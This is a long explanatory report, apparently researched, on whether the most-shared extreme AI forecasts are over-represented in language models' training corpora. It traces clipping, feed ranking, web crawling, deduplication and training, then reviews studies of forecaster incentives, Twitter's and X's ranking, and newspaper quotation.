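# Whether the most-shared AI forecasts are over-represented in language models' training data

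## How an expert's forecast could reach a training corpus

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) gives, or clearly implies, a date or a probability for some future development, such as machines that can do most human jobs. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters make such forecasts in interviews, surveys, essays and posts. Other people repeat a few of them far more than the rest, and the repetitions accumulate on the public web. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word by training on a very large amount of text, much of which developers take from the web. The most-shared forecasts may therefore make up a larger share of the training text than of expert opinion, and they may affect how chatbots answer questions about the future of AI.

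In a hypothetical two-hour interview, a podcast host asks an expert when AI will be able to do most human jobs. The expert answers, "perhaps a 10% chance by 2030, though I could easily be wrong." Somebody then cuts a short clip that includes only the words "by 2030" from that answer. A forecast like this has to pass through six steps before it can influence a language model: statement, excerpt, ranking, republication, crawling and filtering, and training. At each step, a person or their software keeps part of the material and drops the rest.

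### From the interview to the web

Selection begins before anyone edits the recording, because the host picked this guest and this question. The expert chose to answer with a number and attached two hedges, the 10% and the admission of possible error. (A hedge is the condition, range or probability that a speaker attaches to a forecast.) Many experts never give a long interview, and their forecasts may not appear online unless a survey collects them.

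Whoever excerpts an interview decides whether to keep the expert's hedges, and that person may be a journalist, the show's own editor or a stranger who is paid for the clip. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) describes a market in which freelance "clippers" cut long recordings into short videos and collect a fee for every thousand views, from 50 cents to $25 in the campaigns it lists. One organiser in Antwerp runs a network of 40,000 clippers. Clippers look for a provocative moment and often upload dozens of copies of the same clip. The livestreamer Hasan Piker draws about 33,000 views for an average stream and more than 700,000 for an average clip. One clipper in the article works for tech founders, but none of its cases involves an AI forecast. The article therefore establishes a motive for cutting "though I could easily be wrong", but not that clippers have cut such hedges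 from AI forecasts. The motive doesn't particularly favour early dates, since a confident "never" might attract as many views as a confident "2030".

Once the clip is online, software largely decides who sees it. Many platforms use engagement-based ranking, which means that they order posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Twitter's release of its formula was the first by a major social media platform, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The successor company, X (2026), has published the code for its current feed, which gives each post a score for each user:

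Final score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of an action)

The sum covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying to, reposting and lingering on a post. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. None of the fifteen measures whether a clip is faithful to the interview it came from, although a user who feels misled might report it. Ranking affects a training corpus indirectly, because when more people see a forecast, more people can quote, summarise or dispute it online.

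That is republication, which is necessary in this example because a video clip is not text. A text corpus can include the clip's content only after a person or a speech-recognition program has put it into writing, as captions, a transcript, a post or an article. A transcript of the full interview restores the hedge, but the clip's own captions do not, and neither does an article by someone who watched only the clip.

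Some training corpora include video transcripts. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes transcripts of over 1.1 million videos from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels. The videos total more than 470,000 hours, an average of about 26 minutes each, which suggests lectures and talks more than clips. The selection also aimed for channels that publish original material, which should exclude most accounts that rely on other people's interviews. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a mainly Dutch dataset, includes English and Spanish YouTube transcripts machine-translated into Dutch. OpenAI reportedly transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. Google trains its Gemini models on YouTube videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube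 Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*, so some models may be trained on the clip in a form closer to the original.

Republishers choose which speakers to quote as well as which sentences. Blumify, a small company, runs a page of AI leaders' interviews called *What they said, every day*. It links every quotation to its moment in the transcript, so readers can find any qualification the quotation left out. But the company covers only certain people, and its users vote on whom to add. The page listed 51 appearances by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and six by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The gap may only reflect when the site added each of them, but a model trained on the page would still get far more of Amodei's views than LeCun's.

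### From the web to the model

A web crawl is a copy of part of the web, made by a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known crawls come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new one about once a month, each with more than two billion pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation count cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. The crawler cannot save everything, so it gives priority to addresses near the centre of the web's network of links. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the crawler saves only a sample of the pages on most sites.

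Site owners can also block the crawler through a file whose instructions it follows. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) reports that many creators object to the use of their work without payment or credit, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) named Facebook and the New York Times among the sites that block most or all of the crawl. If people argue about the clip on Facebook, the crawl will miss most of the argument but may well include a blogger's summary of it on an open site. A careful newspaper article that restores the "10%" may also be missing because the newspaper blocks the crawler.

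Developers then discard most of the crawl. They apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which pages stay, and deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical text. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with unusually full documentation, these steps cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion, or about 4%. Much of a crawl is repetition. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Deduplication partly solves the problem of the over-shared clip by reducing a hundred identical reposts to one. But it compares wording, so a hundred articles that each describe the "2030" clip in their own words can all survive. Some developers also keep repeats on purpose. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the model developers remove near-copies only within a single crawl, because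 pages that recur across crawls are more likely to contain relevant facts.

The text that remains after filtering is usually combined with academic papers, code and reference works to form the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict words. During pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. A statement that appears in many documents can therefore affect those numbers many times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, preferences and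 tasks, and reward the outputs they want.

At this last step the developer decides how much of each kind of text to include and how often to repeat it. In post-training, the people who write example answers and rate outputs also influence the model. If they prefer cautious answers, the finished model may hedge about 2030 even though the forecasts in its corpus were seldom hedged. A chatbot with web access can also look up the article about the clip and repeat it without having been trained on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the public knows little about how companies develop the most advanced models, so outsiders can rarely tell these influences apart. Much of the evidence about corpora therefore comes from open projects such as Olmo 3.

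### What "extreme" can mean

People call an AI forecast extreme for at least four reasons: it gives an early date, it gives a high probability of disaster, such as human extinction, it is stated with great confidence, whatever the date, or it is a flat dismissal, such as "this will never happen". A forecast can be extreme in one of these ways but not the others. For example, an expert may expect human-level AI in 2028 and think disaster very unlikely.

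The clip in the example kept the expert's date, 2030, but the editor cut the probability, and with it the expert's view that 2030 was most likely too soon. The forecast now sounds very confident, and it also sounds early, because "by 2030" reads as the expected date. If the expert had expressed the same belief as "I doubt it will happen by 2030, though I'd give it 10%", the same kind of cut would have left a flat dismissal. A study that counts only early dates would miss this second case, and one that counts only predictions of doom would miss both.

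All four fit a single definition, in which an extreme forecast is one that lies far from the median of a defined group of experts, in either direction. Both the group and the question have to be fixed first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, shows how much the question matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, it was 2116. A forecast of 2060 would therefore be 13 years later than the median for the first question but 56 years earlier than the median for the second.

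### A skewed record and a wrong forecast

The written record (all the text on the public web that reports or repeats expert forecasts) could misrepresent what experts think by over-repeating extreme forecasts. Those forecasts may still turn out to be correct, which only time can settle.

In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. An expert who said 99% that year would have been well above the panel's upper quartile. A thousand copies of that forecast would have given readers in 2025 a false picture of what the panel believed, even if AI went on to solve one of the problems by 2040.

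A record that represents every expert in proportion will still be wrong if the experts are wrong. Some forecasts only seem to conflict. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work) and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct, because the researcher is forecasting when a capability first exists and the economist is forecasting when it changes the economy. A record that included the researcher's date far more often than the economist's would be lopsided even if both forecasts were correct.

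### Three claims to test

The suspicion that viral forecasts distort language models' output consists of three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

The first claim is that forecasts far from the experts' median make up a larger share of the record when each copy of a forecast counts once than when each expert counts once. Suppose, for illustration, that five of 100 experts say 2030 and the other 95 give later dates. If the web holds 50 copies of each early forecast and two copies of each of the others, the early forecasts make up 250 of 440 copies, or 57%, although only 5% of the experts made them. Testing the claim on real forecasts requires surveys of experts to compare with their public statements, documented cases of clipping and quotation, and experiments on which forecasts are more likely to be ranked highly and quoted.

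The next claim is that the skew survives, at least partly, when a corpus is built. If deduplication in the same example leaves ten differently worded versions of each early forecast and one of each later forecast, the early forecasts' share falls from 57% to 34% (50 of 145), which is still almost seven times their share among the experts. The evidence for this claim comes from dataset documentation and from corpus audits, in which researchers systematically count or sample what a training corpus contains.

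The last claim is that the skew changes a model's stated beliefs, meaning the answers it gives when asked. Asking models about AI's future reveals those beliefs but not where they came from. To find the cause, researchers have to vary the training text and compare the resulting models. No study appears to have followed real forecasts through all six steps, so the case has to combine separate evidence for each claim, and strong evidence for one does not establish another. For example, a model trained on a corpus full of "by 2030" might still answer "perhaps a 10% chance", either because it also learned from the full transcripts or because the people who rated its answers preferred that one.

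## Theory of why some forecasts are repeated more than others

If people copied every forecast equally often, the written record would match expert opinion, no matter how many copies they made. The record is skewed only if the number of copies depends on what a forecast says, or on something correlated with its content, such as the speaker's confidence or fame. There are theoretical reasons to expect several such biases, not all in the same direction.

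### Why early dates might reach print more often

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, a 2015 page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives five reasons to expect too many early dates among public predictions of human-level AI.

One reason some forecasts are repeated more than others is that people seldom state what they think everyone already believes. "Homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", but this is probably weak evidence of what most people think of homeopathy. Authors usually want their books and articles to be surprising, so somebody who agrees with colleagues that human-level AI is a few decades off has less reason to write one than somebody who expects it in five years or five hundred. Both very early and very late forecasts should therefore be over-represented. AI Impacts knew of no other compelling reason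 for late forecasts to get extra publicity.

Concern about the near future makes only forecasts of early dates more likely to be repeated. Someone who expects human-level AI within a decade has more reason to worry about its effects than someone who expects it in a century, so they will probably talk about it more. Publishers are probably also more interested in alarming claims.

People who compile predictions tend to ignore answers of the form "not by then". *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out the rules of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil held that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges in conversation that it is human, and Kapor held that none would. A dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, counted the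 bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.

The same dataset contained several estimates of "70 years", all from one group. Somebody had apparently asked the group's members whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never, and the dataset kept only the "within 70 years" answers. With that method, the result depends mostly on which year the questioner picks. AI Impacts has since corrected at least part of the problem.

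Kurzweil may well win the bet. As of October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave his side an 85% chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. But whoever wins, a dataset that omits Kapor's forecast gives an inaccurate record of what the two men believed in 2002.

Kapor stated his "not by then" view, so a careful compiler can recover it, but other such views go unstated. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they describe. The other five will describe a world without it and may never say when they think it will come. A reader of all ten books would collect five forecasts with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

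The last reason is that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI in particular. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in the MIRI dataset, the median AGI researcher gave a date for human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI Impacts acknowledges that the AGI researchers may know more, so the gap does not prove a bias.

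This selection differs from the other four because it happens before anybody makes a forecast. It skews the record of expert opinion only if the more optimistic experts speak more often, which they may. Of the 41 statements in the dataset since 2000, AGI researchers made 13 and all other AI researchers, a much larger group, made 16.

The first four biases should affect surveys much less. Respondents usually agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and they do not need to say anything surprising. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated, very roughly, that the total effect on the median was less than a decade.

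### The arithmetic of copies

A short formula shows how much uneven copying shifts the average forecast. Let x be the date that an expert gives and w(x) the number of copies of that forecast in the record. Then:

Copy-weighted mean = E[x] + Cov(x, w) / E[w]

E[x] is the ordinary average date, with each expert counted once, and E[w] is the average number of copies per forecast. Cov(x, w) is the covariance of dates and copies, which is negative when early forecasts tend to have more copies than late ones. The average over copies is the sum of the dates on all the copies divided by the number of copies, or E[xw] / E[w]. The formula follows because, by the definition of covariance, E[xw] equals E[x] × E[w] + Cov(x, w).

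The average date in the record differs from the average date among experts only to the extent that a forecast's date covaries with how often it is copied. If the web doubles in size and every forecast gets twice as many copies, the average in the record stays the same, because the covariance and E[w] both double. Fame alone doesn't change it either. If people copy famous experts a thousand times more often than obscure ones, but both groups give the same dates on average, the covariance is zero and the average in the record still matches the average among experts.

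The number of copies is the result of all six steps from the interview to the trained model, so w is a product:

w(x) = s₁(x) × s₂(x) × … × s₆(x)

Each s is the average number of copies that leave a step for every copy that enters it, so small preferences compound. If s is 1.5 times as high for a forecast of 2027 as for a forecast of 2042 at each of the six steps, the 2027 forecast ends up with more than 11 times as many copies. A later step can also undo an earlier one, as when deduplication deletes identical reposts. But if an expert never states a forecast, s₁ is zero, and no later step can produce copies of it.

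The formula describes selection among forecasts and assumes that each one is repeated unaltered. An editor who cuts a hedge changes x, though the number of copies may stay the same. A study of the record has to check for such changes separately by comparing excerpts with their originals.

### An example with ten forecasts

Suppose ten experts forecast when AI will be able to do most human jobs. Nine give dates and the tenth says "never". The table shows two invented records of their forecasts, with the number of copies of each.

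| Forecast | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2042 | 2047 | 2055 | 2070 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Record B | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

When each expert counts once, the median is 2040, halfway between the fifth and sixth forecasts. Record A contains 85 copies, and their median is 2029, so copying has moved the median 11 years earlier, even though "never" is the second most copied forecast.

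One of the ten forecasts is "never", so the set has a median but no mean. For the nine dated forecasts, the formula gives a mean of about 2042 among the experts and about 2032 in Record A.

In Record B, people copy the earliest and latest forecasts equally often. Of the 88 copies, the middle two are 2038 and 2042, so the median is still 2040. But 80 of the copies, or 91%, give either 2027 or "never", the views of two experts out of ten. Someone who read a random sample of this record would conclude that the experts had split into two camps, when most of them are somewhere in between.

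The formula can also measure this kind of distortion if x, instead of being a date, is 1 for a forecast at either end and 0 for any other. E[x] is then the share of the experts' forecasts that are at the ends, which is 20%, and in Record B the covariance term adds 71 percentage points.

A skewed median and a missing middle therefore need separate tests. The first test compares the record's median with the experts' median. The second measures how much of the record comes from the middle of the expert group. The six forecasts from 2032 to 2055 represent 60% of the experts, but 13% of the copies in Record A and 7% in Record B. A record can also have a skewed median without a missing middle. If it has ten copies of the 2035 forecast and one of each other forecast, its median is 2035, but the two ends make up only 11% of the copies.

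Record B also shows how much leaving out people like Kapor can distort the median. If a researcher collects only forecasts with dates, the 40 copies of "never" disappear, 40 of the remaining 48 copies are of the 2027 forecast, and the median falls from 2040 to 2027. Among the experts, dropping the one who said "never" would move the median by only two years, to 2038. So a researcher who searched a corpus only for dates could find a large tilt toward early forecasts even when the median of the full record is the same as the experts' median.

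### Forecasters who profit from attention

So far the experts have said what they believe, and other people have decided what to repeat. But experts know that some forecasts get more attention than others, and they may choose their forecasts accordingly. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model of this for economists who predict growth. An employer pays its forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which goes to whoever turns out to be right:

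Expected pay = base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x) / n(x)

Here x is the forecast, μ is the average outcome that everyone expects, and s is how heavily the employer penalises error. P is the value of the publicity, b is how strongly publicity affects the forecaster's pay, f(x) is the probability that x is right, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who predict x and would share the credit.

If employers care only about accuracy, b is zero and everybody predicts μ. If employers care only about publicity, forecasters avoid the crowd. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If all of them predict 2%, each can expect 0.6% of the publicity (a 60% chance of a hundredth share). The first to switch to 3% can expect 20%. Others then switch too, until 60 forecasters predict 2%, 20 predict 1% and 20 predict 3%,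 so they appear to disagree even though they all hold the same beliefs.

In this example the average forecast remains 2%, because as many people raise their forecasts as lower them. More generally, Laster and colleagues show that the average stays unbiased when the probabilities are symmetric. Their model is therefore a reason to expect fewer forecasts near the middle, but not a bias toward early dates.

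A test of the model used 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, which 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* from 1976 to 1995. Forecasts from independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from press coverage, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Those from industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in these differences, and independent forecasters may also use different methods from corporate ones. The pattern fits the model, but it is only indirect evidence that independent forecasters were seeking press coverage.

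Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tested more directly whether forecasters want to stand out. A forecaster who does should give too little weight to information everyone has, such as the previous round's average forecast. They found this pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey, but not in the Federal Reserve's internal projections, which stay secret for five years and so cannot win anyone publicity. They estimate that the forecasters' true disagreement is 20% to 80% smaller than it appears in the survey.

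All this work concerns forecasts that people can check within a year or so. In the growth model, only a forecaster who was right gets publicity, so a forecast about 2045 can't earn any until then. Laster and colleagues also describe an alternative that suits long-range forecasts better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. A forecaster can become known as a permanent optimist or pessimist, whom journalists call whenever they want that side of the story. Extreme views then bring publicity whether or not they come true. If this hypothesis is right, the same people should be extreme in the same direction year after year. Researchers could check this for AI experts by comparing their old interviews with their new ones.

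### Famous pundits

Tetlock, a psychologist, studied how experts' fame relates to the accuracy of their forecasts. Over about 20 years, he collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The experts were overconfident. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The more famous the experts were, the worse they did, according to Colvin's (2006) summary in *Ditch the 'Experts'*.

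The most relevant result is in *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), which reports that experts who argued "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident and also got less media attention. The correlation between this style and media exposure was a modest 0.28, so style accounts for about 8% of the differences in exposure. Tetlock thinks the causation runs both ways, since journalists may seek out confident experts and confident experts may seek out journalists. In either case, confident forecasts get more coverage and so appear more often in the written record.

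But a forecast can be confident in either direction. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that the less accurate group of experts was far more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible". A preference for such experts would favour AI forecasts of both "certainly by 2027" and "never", as in Record B. However, if the media also prefer stories of change, a confident prediction of upheaval will get more coverage than an equally confident prediction that little will happen. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Tetlock gives the example of a television producer who picks an expert who is sure of a coming coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks the status quo will probably continue.

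Widely repeated AI forecasts are not necessarily wrong. Tetlock's experts answered questions about politics and economics, and the link between fame and error holds only on average. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that the confident experts with one big idea were worse overall but would be over-represented among those who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years.

### The pull toward the middle

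Reputation can have the opposite effect. An expert who wrongly predicts 2027 may face more ridicule than one who was wrong along with everybody else. Employers may prefer caution for the same reason. Among the forecasters Laster and colleagues studied, those at industrial corporations and banks stayed closest to the consensus.

In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain why an expert with good evidence might still move toward the consensus. Suppose public information points to 2050, and an expert has equally reliable private evidence that points to 2030. The honest forecast is 2040. But an audience that assumes the expert is honest can infer from 2040 that the private evidence pointed to 2030. Because the expert believes 2040 is the best estimate, they expect that evidence to look ten years off when the true date is known. It would be better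 for the expert's reputation if the evidence seemed to have pointed to 2040, and to give that impression the expert has to announce 2045.

A contest in which only the most accurate forecaster gets attention has the reverse effect, for the same reason as in the growth model: it pays to be right when few others are. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one equation:

Forecast = (1 − α) × public expectation + α × private evidence

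In the example, the honest value of α is one half. An expert who worries mainly about reputation uses a smaller α and might say 2045. One who mainly wants to win the contest uses a larger α and might say 2035. The expert gives the honest answer only when the two motives balance exactly. If concern for reputation is strong enough, the audience stops trusting precise numbers, and the expert can credibly say only whether the evidence points to an earlier or later date than the consensus.

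Evidence is mixed on which motive is stronger. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which financial analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, and another whose results fit herding toward it. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) found that economists' forecasts become more radical and less accurate as the economists become older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, their growth forecasts move another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus with every ten years of experience. But a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), contradicted an earlier version of Lamont's result using data from a different survey, and attributed the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods.

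Marinovic and colleagues review findings that analysts herd more when the outlook is uncertain and when the event is further away. Forecasts of human-level AI have usually been both uncertain and long-range, so herding could be strong in AI forecasting. On the other hand, an AI company that raises money by promising fast progress has little reason to discourage its staff from giving early dates.

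Extreme forecasts can be over-represented in the record even if experts are cautious about stating them, because reputation affects what experts say and the audience's tastes affect what gets repeated. Suppose that fear of ridicule stops half of the experts whose private forecast is 2027 from saying so, but people repeat each stated 2027 forecast ten times as often as a 2042 forecast. For each expert who holds the view, the record will still contain five times as many copies of the 2027 forecast as of the 2042 forecast. If fear silences 95% of them instead, it will contain half as many, and the 2027 forecast will be under-represented even though people repeat it more often when an expert states it.

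Expert opinion is also harder to measure when experts shade their stated forecasts toward the consensus. If many experts privately expect 2035 but say 2045, a much-copied forecast of 2030 will look further from expert opinion than it is. Anonymous surveys should reduce this problem, since nobody can ridicule an unnamed respondent, but they may not remove it. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous, yet Gemmi and Valchev argue that its respondents reuse the numbers they have already given under their own names to save effort.

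## Experiments on ranking and quotation

Measurements are needed, as well as theory, to show how strongly each step from the interview to the corpus favours some forecasts over others. Researchers have measured similar preferences using political tweets, news articles, debate sentences and headlines. None of these studies varied the date or probability in a forecast, so their results apply to AI forecasts only by analogy.

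### What Twitter's ranking showed people

A feed full of angry tweets may result from the ranking or from the accounts the person chose to follow. To separate the two, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two versions of each person's Twitter feed at the same moment. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as the chronological version. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and rated the author's emotions and, for political tweets, how far left or right the tweet was and whether it expressed hostility to the other side.

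The researchers report that the ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, more partisanship by 0.24 and more animosity towards the other political side by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, in this case the scores of the chronological tweets. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 32% of the chronological tweets would be angrier than the average ranked tweet, and about 41% would be more partisan. Both figures would be 50% if the ranked and chronological averages were the same.

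These shifts in the average are modest, but they could have a larger effect on the share of extreme tweets. If ranking moved a whole bell curve up by 0.24 standard deviations, the share of tweets more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise 1.7-fold, from 2.3% to 3.9%. That is slightly more than the 1.5-fold preference in the earlier six-step example. Ratings on a short scale don't closely follow a bell curve, so the calculation shows only that a small average effect is compatible with a large effect on rare, extreme items.

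Milli and colleagues measured partisanship as distance from the centre, so far-left and far-right tweets both scored highly. Forecasts can also be extreme in either direction, such as "2027" and "never", but an extreme date is not a political position, and a tweet that predicts human-level AI by 2027 can be calm. The result for anger probably applies best to forecasts. An angry statement of almost any forecast should rank higher than a calm statement of the same one.

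Participants also said, for each tweet they had judged, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than chronological political tweets. The wide spread of an AI forecast is therefore weak evidence that readers found it worth reading. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what each participant wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, though partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side dropped out. A feed based on what people say they want might therefore still hide sceptics' forecasts from enthusiasts, and vice versa.

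Arguments may explain part of the gap between what people value and what the ranking shows them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in late 2024. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment, and replies were only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. If the explanation is right, a forecast can spread because it annoys people. "AI will take every job by 2027" and "AI never will" would then spread further than "probably around 2040", which few people would bother to argue with.

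Ranking also affects whose forecasts people see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed Milli and colleagues' data for 376 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 94 participants' chronological timelines and 179 participants' ranked timelines. Six of the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological timelines belonged to news organisations, such as the New York Times and the Associated Press. None of the six made the top ten in the ranked timelines, where accounts that posted more agitating content gained exposure.

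Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, likewise found that the ranking demotes posts by traditional media. In their seven-week experiment, which 4,965 users completed in 2023, people who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched the ranking off kept following such accounts, so past rankings can affect a chronological feed too. This suggests that a newspaper article that includes an expert's caveats about an AI forecast may reach fewer people than an activist's summary that omits them.

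X has changed its ranking system since these experiments. It added its language model, Grok, to the code in 2025 and released a new system that uses Grok's architecture in January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. X still ranks by predicted engagement, but the code does not show how strongly today's feed favours anger. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on models, lists or settings that X had not released. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether the 0.47 figure still holds.

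### How active readers lift extreme articles

Milli and colleagues compared two feeds at a single moment, but popularity also builds on itself, because people click on what is near the top and their clicks help to keep it there. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple news platform to study this loop. It ranks articles by popularity, separately for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers. Whenever a reader clicks on an article, its popularity in each of the three rankings grows:

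Gain in popularity = (1 + η × h) × (1 − λ × d)

Here h is 1 if the reader also likes or shares the article and 0 if not, and d is 0 in the ranking for the reader's own group and 1 in the other two. The platform's owner controls η and λ. η (eta) is the reward for active engagement. If η is 100, a click followed by a like counts as much as 101 plain clicks. λ (lambda) is the degree of personalisation. If λ is 0, all three groups see the same ranking, and if λ is 1, each group's ranking ignores the other two groups.

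In one experiment, 432 Americans saw lists of ten articles about the same event, in random order, with two articles from each of five political positions. Moving an article up one place made participants about 9% more likely to click on it. Participants preferred articles that matched their own political position. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for moderates and centrists.

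That last gap gives extreme readers their extra influence. Suppose extreme readers like or share 50% of the articles they click on, and everybody else likes or shares 35%. If η is 100, an average click by an extreme reader adds 51 points of popularity and an average click by anyone else adds 36, so an extreme reader's click counts about 1.4 times as much. Extreme readers tend to click on extreme articles, which moves those articles up the ranking, where less extreme readers click on them more often.

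The researchers simulated this process with 250 artificial readers who behaved like the participants, and ran it 1,000 times for each setting. As either η or λ increased, the artificial readers clicked on articles further from the centre. In a later experiment with 1,534 people, real clicks updated the rankings. One version had no personalisation and no reward for engagement (λ = 0, η = 0), and the other had high levels of both (λ = 1, η = 100). In the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15% to 20% less often. The clicked articles were further from the centre on average for all four topics, although the increase for climate change was not statistically significant.

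Extreme readers can raise extreme articles in the ranking for everyone only when everyone sees the same ranking, and the researchers tested that case only in the simulation. In the experiment, rankings were fully personalised, so extreme readers could affect only their own side's ranking, and centrists' clicks did not change significantly. The experiment also changed both parameters at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

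When only clicks counted towards the ranking, centrist articles did best, with an average rank of 2.4 out of ten. The mechanism would apply to AI forecasts only if people with extreme expectations about AI liked and shared more than people with moderate ones. This is plausible, since somebody who expects upheaval by 2027 has an urgent reason to tell others. However, D'Ignazi and colleagues measured political views on topics they had chosen for being controversial, and their articles carried labels such as "left" or "center", which AI forecasts do not have.

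If the mechanism applies, personalisation might affect the shape of the record more than its median. Enthusiasts would push "2027" up their own feeds, and sceptics would push up "never". A web crawl can collect what both groups write, and the result could look like Record B.

### Which sentences newspapers quote

A platform can rank only the excerpts that people have already made. To study how journalists choose excerpts, Tan, Peng and Smith (2018), in *You are no Jack Kennedy*, compared transcripts of American presidential debates from 1980 to 2016 with newspaper coverage in the following week. They took the 10% of sentences that newspapers quoted most from each debate. They paired each one with a less-quoted sentence of similar length that the same politician had spoken within three turns of it, which gave them about 14,000 pairs. Because both sentences in a pair come from the same speaker,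 the speaker's fame cannot explain why newspapers preferred one.

Newspapers' choices of which sentences to quote were hard to predict. Two hundred online workers picked the more-quoted sentence 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier trained on the wording picked it 66% of the time. In one pair, newspapers quoted Bernie Sanders's sentence about "casino capitalist" greed 23 times and never quoted his sentence about helping small businesses, but three of five workers chose the one about small businesses.

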